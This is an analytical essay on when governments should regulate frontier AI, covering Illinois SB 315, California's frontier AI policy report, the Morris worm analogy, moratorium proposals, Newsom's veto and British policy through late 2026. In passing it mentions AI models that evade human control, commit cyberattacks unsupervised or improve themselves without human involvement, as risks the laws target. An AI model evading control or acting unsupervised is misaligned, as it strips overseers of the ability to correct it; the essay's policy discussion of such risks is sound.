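The social media lesson came up again in Illinois in April 2026, when state senators held two days of hearings on nearly 50 AI bills. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from the Chicago suburbs, told them that government had got social media wrong and "we cannot afford to get AI wrong". "Will we act on the lessons we have already learned?" she asked, according to Illinois Public Media's *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*.

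Edly-Allen sponsored SB 315, which was largely modeled on the California and New York laws but also required annual outside audits. In May she told Moore (2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*) why she was in a hurry. Like Vestager at Princeton, she pointed to how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users, a mark she said Netflix took ten years to reach and Facebook four and a half. She said legislation usually moved slowly, but "we really feel the need to move as fast as possible".

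ChatGPT's rapid adoption is decent evidence that people can come to rely on AI faster than they did on earlier products. But ChatGPT reached its 100 million users in early 2023, so if mass adoption closes the window, Illinois was three years late. Edly-Allen could have replied that adoption by businesses was still incomplete. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce, which was not pushing for new rules, told Illinois Public Media that companies were still at an early stage. That would make a reasonable case for quick rules on how employers and banks use AI, but SB 315 regulates the companies that build the largest models.

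The legislature did move fast. Senators announced the bill on May 13 and passed it about a week later by 52 votes to 5. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that, in between, they amended it to clarify who could carry out the audits and to move a deadline from 2027 to 2028. The House passed the bill on May 27 by 110 votes to 0. In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, presents it as protection against "the most catastrophic risks" of advanced AI.

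Didech's emphasis had changed by the time Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, paraphrases him as saying that the harms were not theoretical. "We have already seen the first AI-inspired mass shooting," he told the audience, and he also cited an attack on a city's water and drainage utility in which somebody had used AI. He alluded as well to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

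If Didech was right about those harms, Illinois had a reason to act that did not depend on an early window. Benifei had made a similar argument for the EU's AI Act. But the examples fit the law less well than they seem to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or another serious crime without supervision, or a model that evades human control. In a shooting that AI inspired, a person still committed the crime, and an attack on one water utility would have to be extraordinarily destructive to qualify.

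Mythos is a better example because it shows what a model can do. So is the testimony of Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who told legislators that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. This is far stronger evidence than the "early signs" Wiener's office cited in 2023. But it is still evidence about a future disaster, and supporters of SB 315 had to rely on foresight for the harms the law mainly addresses. Edly-Allen did so openly when she called for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" on the day of the signing (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

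Didech also said that with cars, electricity and air travel, government built safeguards that let people trust the technology, rather than banning it or taking "a hands-off approach". Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had made the car comparison at the 2023 Senate hearing, where he listed the federal agencies that regulate motor vehicles.

Cars are an awkward precedent for anyone who thinks the window for regulation closes early. Congress passed the main federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, when Americans had already built their suburbs around driving and the car companies were among the most powerful in the country. The law came very late and still did a lot of good. An advocate of early action could point to the deaths in the meantime, and to Booker's reminder that tens of thousands of people still die on the roads each year. But Didech used cars to show that safeguards are normal,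 which they are, and not that safeguards have to come first.

The strongest early-window claim in Illinois came from House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch, who said after the signing that decisions made today would settle whether people use AI "for good or for ill" (Emanuel Chris Welch's office's *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*). Taken literally, this leaves later legislatures very little to do. But his colleague Didech told Dougherty that he expected to keep working on AI, with medical care and education as likely next subjects.

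### Why Congress's inaction is a separate argument

"We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," Edly-Allen said at the signing. This is mainly a claim about who should legislate. States license barbers because Congress doesn't, and a state that has never done so could start this year or in ten years without losing much. Congress's failure to act gives Illinois a reason to legislate, but it is a reason to do so now only if delay would do harm, either because people are getting hurt or because AI is becoming harder to control.

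A sponsor who wants a state law this year has to show both that AI is entrenching quickly and that Congress is unlikely to pass a good law soon. Quick entrenchment would be a reason for somebody to act soon, but if Congress were about to pass a good law, Illinois might do best to leave the matter alone. Each claim needs its own evidence. Congress's long failure to pass a privacy law is useful evidence of how Congress behaves, but not of how fast hospitals are coming to depend on chatbots.

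Pritzker said Congress and the president had not acted because many were "captive to special interests" that profit when the industry has no rules. If AI companies are using their growing wealth to block legislation, Congress's inaction is itself a sign that the industry has become entrenched, and every year of delay will make the next bill harder to pass.

Illinois provides evidence on both sides. Industry donors spent millions on "pro-AI" candidates in the 2026 primaries, but Illinois Public Media described the results as mixed. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported SB 315, as did Anthropic, and no House member voted against it. SB 315 was the third frontier AI law, and its easy passage would be surprising if the industry's power were making such laws harder to pass.

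But the laws had also become less demanding. In 2023, Altman had been willing to accept a federal license. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue developers who failed to take reasonable care, while Illinois required only published plans, incident reports and audits. Edly-Allen had first sponsored a stricter bill with added protections for children, but she told Moore that she dropped it because of "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. The votes alone don't show whether the companies had become powerful enough to block tougher bills or the sponsors had learned to write bills that reasonable companies could accept.

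Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, supported SB 315 but told Schweikert that its standards were modest and reflected what lawmakers thought was politically achievable. He worried that the standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm". Marcus had used the same phrase before the Senate three years earlier to describe what happens when government acts too slowly.

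## The California working group's argument from policy windows

The most scholarly American version of the early-window argument also centers on the worry that early choices get locked in. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make it in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047. They argue that security flaws became permanent features of the internet because nobody fixed them in time, and warn that the chance to govern AI well may not last either.

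Newsom chose three people to lead the working group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who runs Berkeley's college of computing. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing, and 18 other scholars contributed. The group released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. The group took no position on any specific bill, but it favored laws that require companies to disclose what they know. By September, Senator Wiener's office was quoting the report in support of SB 53.

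The report does not mention Collingridge. The phrase "social media" appears only in the bibliography, in the entry for a magazine article urging platforms to share data with researchers. The long case studies are about the early internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. The report therefore gives legislators no expert backing for the claim that government regulated social media too late.

### From trusted users to the Morris worm

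Engineers designed the internet's first protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, for a small community whose members trusted one another. Bommasani and colleagues write that academics were calling for better security while the Defense Department was building the network. They cite a 1976 article that reported 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program intended to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself from computer to computer, and he could not stop it. According to the working group, the Morris worm compromised 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day.

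The government then prosecuted Morris but did not address the flaws. Prosecutors won their first conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Morris got probation, community service and a fine. Meanwhile, the internet was becoming a commercial network with many more interested parties, including service providers and copyright owners. By 2002, according to the group, the flaws "had effectively become locked in" and the opportunity to secure the internet's foundations had passed.

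The group concludes from this that "Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". It adds that if the people who fear the most extreme risks from AI are right, "and we are uncertain if they will be", the consequences of inaction now are extremely serious. The group openly acknowledges this uncertainty, but doesn't say how likely those people are to be right. As with SB 294, the threat of a disaster would also be a reason to hurry whether or not any window was closing.

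Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI differs from the internet, because developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release. These differences weaken the analogy. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which nobody could have done with the internet, but it cannot withdraw a model that anybody can download.

### Whether an early rule would have secured the internet

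Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated the worm, and its findings support the claim that control was getting harder. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) reports that the Internet grew from about 200 host computers in 1982 to more than 60,000 by early 1989. These computers belonged to over 500 networks, and no agency managed the Internet as a whole.

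A "policy window" can mean a time when a technology is easy to change or a time when legislators are interested in changing it. The internet was easiest to change around 1982, but Congress had no reason to ask about it until the Morris worm in 1988.

The federal government had unusual leverage over the early internet because it was paying for much of the network. In 1985 the National Science Foundation made the internet protocols standard at its six supercomputing centers. It could presumably have set security conditions in the same way, but only if someone had known what conditions to set.

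The 1976 article shows how difficult that was. Theodore Linden of the National Bureau of Standards wrote it, and the Bureau published its own edition, *Operating System Structures to Support Security and Reliable Software* (1976). Linden was writing about operating systems, not network protocols. Most of the 339 crimes were simple frauds by employees with access to computerized accounts, and he noted that these frauds had not exploited operating system weaknesses. The working group lists falling hardware costs among the security measures he suggested, but he mentioned them only as a trend that made better designs more feasible.

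Linden did propose a promising idea: running each part of a program in a "small protection domain" with access only to what it needed for its task. Twelve years later, this might have limited what the worm could do once it had broken into a mail program. But Linden warned that the ideas in his survey were "quite controversial" and that many of his colleagues would disagree with some of them. If a legislature had made his designs compulsory in 1976, it would have been taking sides in an unsettled technical dispute.

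The worm attacked vulnerable computers rather than the network, which GAO compares to a roadway. It entered them through flaws in two common programs and by guessing passwords. Zittrain (2008) explains in *Cybersecurity and the Generative Dilemma* that some users had chosen their own login names as passwords, and that the worm also tried a list of 432 common ones. Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs for both flaws within about a day, although several vendors reportedly still had none a month later. Rules about passwords and prompt repairs would probably have slowed the worm. They would also have been useful in 1995 or 2005, so the window for adopting them had not closed.

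The internet also had a deeper flaw that was much harder to undo. Zittrain, who later served as a senior adviser to the working group, writes that the internet's channels of communication are also channels of control, so the connection that brings someone a message can also bring a program that takes over the machine. AT&T had a similar problem when callers discovered that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the tone that controlled its long-distance lines, and used the whistle to make free calls. AT&T ran the whole network, so it could move the control signals out of its customers' reach. CompuServe, a commercial network of the 1980s, avoided the problem by mostly letting subscribers exchange data but not programs.

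Zittrain calls such networks "secure and sterile". The same fix would have stopped people from installing new software over the internet, and being able to do so was a large part of what made it useful. After the worm, he writes, "it was simply not clear what curative changes could be made" without altering the internet's purpose, and the records of the discussions contain no sign that anyone considered such changes.

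The internet is therefore good evidence that control gets harder with time, but weak evidence that legislators could have written a useful rule early. A strict rule in the 1970s might have produced a safer network that far fewer people wanted. Bommasani and colleagues credit the early design with "transformative benefits", but they don't ask how many of those benefits a secure design would have preserved.

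### What the flaws cost

Nobody officially counted the computers the Morris worm infected. GAO traced the press's figure of 6,000 to an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, or at most about 5% of connected machines. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, says it infected at least 5%. The working group's range of 5 to 10% is possible, but it leaves out the lower estimates. The worm destroyed no files, although experts told GAO that a few changes could have made it far more harmful.

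The group's figure for the long-run damage has bigger problems. The group blames the missed opportunity for "losses to consumers" of 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP a year, citing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But *Cybercrime Losses* (Thomas 2020), the underlying study by a NIST economist, estimated losses to businesses and excluded crimes aimed at individuals.

The estimate is for 2016, but Thomas worked from a 2005 survey that 8,079 of 36,000 businesses answered. For the low figure, $167.9 billion, he assumed every business that didn't answer had lost nothing. For the high figure, $770 billion, he assumed the businesses that answered were typical. In his simulations, 90% of the results fell below 2.5% of GDP. He thought the old data probably made his estimates too low, because the digital economy more than doubled between 2005 and 2016.

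Even a perfect count of cybercrime would not measure how much harm missing the window caused. Thomas included embezzlement and fraud, and a more secure network would have prevented only some of these crimes. Linden's employees were already stealing through computers in 1974, when very few people had a network connection.

### Tobacco, energy and the missing cases

In the tobacco case, strong studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. The companies' own research confirmed the link, but they paid for public statements that emphasized doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each pack, after the industry lobbied against anything stronger. Weak federal rules also overrode tougher efforts by the states. The companies did not settle with the states until 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

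The energy case is similar. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. According to a study the working group cites, scientists at ExxonMobil later modeled global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy. Meanwhile, the company told the public that such projections were uncertain.

Both cases are good arguments for making companies disclose their research and letting outsiders check it, but they don't show that there was an early window in Collingridge's sense. Cigarettes and oil were already huge industries when the evidence of harm arrived, so even a rule made in the 1950s or 1960s, when the science was new, would have come late in the life of the product. The tobacco case does support the claim that entrenched industries resist control, since the companies were strong enough to weaken the warning.

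The working group looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a reasonable way to study missed chances, but it selects for them. The three short cases, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, are all successes for regulation. The group includes no case where a strict early rule was a mistake or where waiting helped, so its cases cannot show how often a legislature that acts early gets things right. Europe's early law on genetic engineering, which became outdated as the field developed, would have been an awkward but useful addition.

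The seat belt requirement, like the 1966 law on vehicle safety, came late and still succeeded. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, and belts have since saved over 8,900 lives a year. Bommasani and colleagues answer that AI changes many times faster than cars did, so society has "just a fraction of the time". They may be right about the speed of AI, but the history of seat belts can't establish it.

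### The evidence dilemma and laws that produce evidence

The group takes a more direct argument from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. If AI suddenly becomes much more capable, it may even be impossible to reduce the risk in time.

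The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge worried that waiting would let people come to depend on a technology, while Bengio's group worries that a danger will arrive before anyone has prepared for it. The evidence dilemma is therefore a reason to prepare, but not evidence of entrenchment.

The working group's answer is to pass early laws whose main product is evidence. It recommends four kinds of measure:

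- Developers would publish information about their training data, safety and security practices, tests before release, and how people use their models.
- Outside researchers would get legal protection when they look for flaws, because companies' terms of service can expose them to bans or lawsuits.
- Employees could report dangerous conduct without retaliation, possibly even when the conduct broke no law.
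- Developers would have to report harmful incidents to the government, and users could do so voluntarily.

Such laws are attractive because they are useful whether the risks prove large or small. Disclosures help legislators find out sooner if the risks are large and help to show if they are small, in which case companies have mostly lost some time on paperwork. Developers still have much to disclose. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% about the effects of their models in use.

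Some evidence becomes public without a law. Much of the new evidence of weapons risks that Wiener's office quoted from the group came from documents that AI companies published voluntarily. An opponent could call this a reason to wait. A supporter could answer that companies can stop publishing when the findings become embarrassing, which the tobacco industry's history makes plausible.

The working group does not discuss how this approach worked when it was tried on the internet. After the Morris worm, the Defense Department funded a center at Carnegie Mellon University to gather and share information about threats to the network. According to Zittrain, the number of incidents it recorded roughly doubled each year from 1997 to 2003. In 2004 it stopped publishing a count because attacks had become so common. The United States had about 15 years of evidence that the problem was growing, and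 the internet still became less safe. The center may have kept things from getting even worse, but nobody had the authority to act on its evidence across the whole network.

Bommasani and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They write that transparency alone won't repair harm, and they want government to have a concrete plan for using what companies disclose. Without such a plan, evidence-gathering can become an excuse for delay, as some advocates of stricter laws complain.

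The working group also wants laws to change as the evidence does, and its own summary of AI shows why. In June 2025 it reported that experts broadly agreed models could not independently carry out programming projects lasting several days. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Most of the working group's advice about revision concerns thresholds. The group thinks legislators should not rely on training compute alone, because better methods need less of it and it does not reflect how widely people use a model. It would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. It also thinks officials should be able to change the number and replace the measure. Its example is the EU AI Act, which lets the regulator consider other criteria, such as test results and the number of business users, and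 sets up a scientific panel that can flag dangerous models below the threshold.

The group recommends starting incident reporting with a narrow list of harms and widening the list after regular reviews. It cites California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. This is modest evidence that a state can keep a disclosure law up to date. Because those amendments widened the law, they are weaker evidence of whether legislators would narrow one that proved unnecessary.

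### Responses to the draft

More than 60 people and organizations commented on the March draft. Academics, businesses and nonprofit groups each sent at least a quarter of the responses. The working group summarized the responses without naming who sent them, and said it disagreed with many of the criticisms.

Some respondents objected to the comparison with tobacco and oil companies, because AI developers already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. The group had said it wasn't attributing those companies' motives to AI developers. Others complained that the cases generally described successful policies and left out failures. Respondents also wanted clearer definitions of an adverse event, and warned that outside evaluators had few agreed standards. Everyone who discussed compute thresholds saw significant flaws in them, but some thought them necessary and others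 wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

The AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and research institutions, publicly posted its comments as *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. After the final report came out, a policy adviser at the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI disclosure, judged it a positive step, according to the organization's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

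In the final version, the group added recent evidence of risk and more about conflicts between state and federal rules. It acknowledged that compulsory disclosure can raise First Amendment free-speech problems, sharpened its criticism of compute thresholds, and put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of adverse events. It did not add a case in which a strict early rule had failed.

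Several respondents doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI, and a few were pessimistic that anyone could oversee it meaningfully. Their doubts matter even for a law that only collects information, because officials must still read and investigate the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger.

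## The case for waiting until AI is better understood

Advocates of waiting also worry about lock-in, but their concern is that early laws will be hard to change. Large companies can more easily afford to comply with a law based on bad guesses than small ones can. Once agencies, lawyers and the surviving companies have adapted to the law, few of them have much reason to want it changed.

A legislature that waits can still pass a law next year, without first having to overcome opposition from people who have come to depend on a bad one.

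### Thierer's learning period

The best-known version of this argument is *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, which Adam Thierer wrote in May 2024 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He proposed that Congress bar new AI agencies, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and override state laws that hindered a national market. This would give room to grow to small companies and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. Policymakers would meanwhile learn which problems deserved regulation by "testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules".

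Thierer would have left much existing law in place. A bank that used AI to discriminate would still break civil rights law, and states would keep some of their traditional authority over areas such as insurance and education. He also accepted that policymakers could fill gaps "as necessary" or use milder measures such as transparency, so a narrow disclosure law might have fit within his learning period.

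A year later, Thierer (2025) took a firmer position in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, telling a House working group that a moratorium should at a minimum stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. He was worried about the number of AI bills. Legislators across the country had introduced more than 900 by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024, and many didn't agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* attributes this disagreement to AI being a large collection of different methods, and argues that a rule for all of it will therefore either catch harmless uses or miss new ones. Supporters of a moratorium took these arguments to Congress in 2025.

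Thierer also gave an example of regulation that outlasts its reasons. In 1996 Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission to refrain from regulating in certain cases where less regulation would help competition. By his account, the commission mostly ignored the order. If he is right, even an instruction from Congress may not be enough to remove old rules.

But his two models for a moratorium suggest that pauses can also become entrenched. Congress passed a temporary ban on certain internet taxes in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. A 2004 law limited federal regulation of private human spaceflight, and those limits run until 2028. Congress may have kept these measures because they worked, but neither was a short pause followed by better-informed rules.

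Thierer did not say in either document how long the AI moratorium should last or what finding would end it. In 2024 he proposed that federal agencies look for existing rules that might already cover or overregulate AI, and find ways for government to use it. Congress would not have learned from either task whether a frontier model could help somebody build a weapon. He also wanted Congress to stop the regulators "before it is too late", which is an early-window argument for a moratorium.

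### The internet policy of the 1990s

The main precedent for waiting is the Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which 18 federal agencies prepared under presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. According to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter, Magaziner described the framework as a government commitment not to act. The White House thought internet rules would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if written for a specific technology.

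The administration also considered how laws become hard to repeal. It wanted other countries to agree quickly not to put tariffs on goods and services delivered online, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs".

Thierer credits this policy with the success of the American digital economy, which was producing $2.6 trillion of value a year by 2022, or 10% of GDP. It grew enormously under light regulation, but the figure doesn't show how much of that growth light regulation caused. Thierer's comparison with Europe can't settle the question either, because Europe also lacks a proper capital market, as Vestager pointed out.

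The 1997 policy was less passive than Magaziner's description suggests. The Clinton White House supported new copyright treaties and uniform contract law, and called government action against online fraud "appropriate". It thought binding rules for electronic payments were premature, but it wanted officials to monitor experiments with them case by case and said self-regulation might not be enough in the long run.

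It also described when it would stop waiting. If industry could not protect privacy effectively, the administration would "reevaluate this policy", and if industry did not promptly address the collection of data from children, government might have to step in. Congress passed a children's online privacy law the following year but never passed a general one. The administration had set no date or measure for judging whether self-regulation had failed, so nobody ever had to acknowledge a failure.

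A bigger problem with the precedent is that it involved less serious harm. In 1997, waiting mostly meant that some online shoppers would lose money or privacy in the meantime. Waiting is much riskier if the first serious mistake could kill thousands of people. Section 230, the liability shield that several senators regret, also comes from this period, so even people who admire the period's light regulation disagree about which parts to copy.

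### Andreessen Horowitz against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed business case against SB 1047. On August 2, 2024, its chief legal officer sent Senator Wiener a 14-page letter arguing that the bill would help the largest companies (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Developers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, what harms a model might cause and whether their safety plan might fail to prevent them. The firm wrote that big software companies have "armies of lawyers" for this work, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

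The firm added that the lawyers would tell their clients to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates nearly useless. It cited research on financial reporting which found that additional disclosures made analysts' decisions worse past a certain point. This is a serious objection even to a mild disclosure law, because a regulator can learn less from 500 pages than from 20.

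The objection about startups depends on how many the bill would have covered. Wiener pointed out that it exempted models costing less than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that startups routinely passed that mark, citing the many that had raised more than $100 million from investors. But a company can raise that much without spending it all on training one model.

The letter also misapplies the bill's compute threshold. It counts at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, up from none 16 months earlier, based on the compute used in their whole training. In the definition the letter quotes, that threshold applies to the compute used to fine-tune, or further train, a model the bill already covers. The general point still holds, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year and a fixed threshold would cover more models over time. The firm compared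 this to the 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which would now apply to a smartphone.

SB 1047 addressed this by letting a new state agency change the thresholds from 2027. The firm objected to that too, because the bill did not limit the agency's discretion. Each complaint is reasonable alone, but together they leave little room for any threshold. Someone who fears that early rules will become hard to change should want an easy way to correct them, and could have asked for limits on the agency's power instead.

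The firm's best argument was that there was no agreed way to measure AI safety, so neither companies nor their auditors would know what counted as passing. House Science Committee Democrats, who, unlike the firm, had no startups to protect, made the same point to the speaker of the California Assembly that month. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and described the standards and evaluations the bill relied on as "significantly underdeveloped". A supporter of the bill could reply that companies would develop better tests faster if the law required them to test, but companies and auditors would still have had to guess a lot in the first few years.

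Parts of the firm's public campaign were less careful. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the firm accused the bill of making developers prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for certain dangerous purposes. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty, and the firm's letter to Wiener quotes that definition. After the bill failed, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm and one of the bill's most forceful opponents, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate, according to Brice (2024) in *Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation*.

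### Newsom's veto and Wiener's reply

Governor Newsom gave two kinds of reasons for vetoing SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and only one was about timing. Apart from timing, Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* to using a model's cost and computation to decide which developers the bill would cover. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether people used a system for risky purposes and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

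These objections would apply equally to the same bill in 2034. They are also in tension with the complaint from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the thresholds would catch too many models, since Newsom thought they would miss some dangerous ones.

Newsom argued about timing more cautiously than Thierer. He granted that serious harm was plausible but doubted that legislators had yet written a useful rule. He called AI "a technology still in its infancy", said that adaptability was critical, and wanted any law to rest on an empirical study of how AI's abilities were developing. He noted that a federal AI safety institute was preparing guidance and that state agencies were studying threats to California's infrastructure. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

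He didn't explain why the bill wasn't adaptable enough. The version that Andreessen Horowitz attacked in August already let an agency update the thresholds, and the veto message does not discuss that power.

Some people doubted that these were his real reasons. Earlier that month Newsom had told a business conference that the bill would have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi did not believe that Newsom found the bill too narrow, and thought he was protecting his presidential ambitions. The skeptics get some support from the fact that exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold. However, SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light.

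In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener said the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had called the risks urgent while asking for caution. The first two criticisms don't really conflict, because a badly aimed bill can burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Wiener made a stronger point when he said he would have welcomed Newsom's input while there was still time to amend the bill. He also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

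Wiener said he would work with the governor's expert group so that California could act "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs". He again treated a disaster as the deadline for acting. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, came closer to arguing that legislating would get harder, saying the veto showed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry".

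Newsom's delay did have two advantages over Thierer's proposal. It assigned a named group to study the issue, and the legislature used the group's report the following year.

### Britain's decision to wait

Britain also tried to learn before legislating. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that the country would not rush to regulate, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. His government left AI to existing regulators and set up an institute to test frontier models. In early 2024 it accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to seek a law on the most powerful models, but two years later it had not introduced one.

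By then the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had provided some of the missing understanding. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that frontier AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). After talking to the institute and the heads of AI companies, he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called this a tipping point and said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

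Burnham still did not promise a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted common international principles first. Britain will seek them in a "Manchester Compact", covering matters such as human oversight and incident reporting, at the G20 summit in November 2027. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a comprehensive AI law, and the government responded by stressing the role of existing regulators. But Burnham conceded that governments might need to start on safeguards before the summit.

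So Britain's reason for waiting had changed. Sunak's reason was that AI wasn't well enough understood, which would weaken as people learned more. Burnham's reason is that other countries have to agree, which British research can't bring about.

There is a decent case for his position, since American and Chinese companies lead the field and a British law would have limited power over them. But if Britain waits for America to agree, it may wait a long time. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham asked the United Nations in September for "a single set of global principles and standards", hours after President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence.

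The government was also hesitant. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, noted in September that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported two weeks later that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Waiting was supposed to settle these questions, but after more than three years it apparently had not.

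### What changed by late 2026

Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, changed his position the most. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report that he commissioned and California published on November 18, 2026, recommends that the state be able to cap AI's self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, so California returned to one of the bill's central ideas two years after the veto.

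This doesn't prove the veto was a mistake. Newsom had said he wanted evidence first, and by 2026 there was much more of it. But the new powers would be considerably more intrusive than those in the old bill, and the state would set them up in a hurry.

Thierer, by contrast, still objected to intervention in June 2026, after the federal government forced Anthropic to take down its most advanced models. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes him and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticizing the "escalation of government intervention". Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda called his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

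The executives' complaint exposes a gap in the case for waiting. An alarmed government regulated AI companies using the powers it already had, with less warning and fewer limits than a statute might have provided. Advocates of waiting had assumed that without new AI laws, companies would be left alone while everyone learned. A law passed in 2024 might not have prevented the government from acting this way.

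Other skeptics of heavy regulation were ready for a limited law by the end of the year. After the November elections, the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also saw a chance for light regulation that "addresses core concerns". His reason was political. Many members of the new Congress wanted strict rules, the president could veto them, and a modest law might satisfy both. The bargain is sensible, but his argument for it doesn't depend on anything people had learned about AI.

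A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, also argued for delay, defending a moratorium as a compromise that put getting regulation right ahead of "getting it fast". In December 2026, AEI contributor Bronwyn Howell argued that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. Howell (2026) wrote in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that "the AI application genie is already out of the bottle". People who wanted to legislate early had warned that AI applications would spread while governments waited.

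## Timing arguments in the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws

Thierer and other advocates of waiting could only try to persuade state legislators. In May 2025, House Republicans tried to take the decision away from the states with a bill that would have stopped them from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

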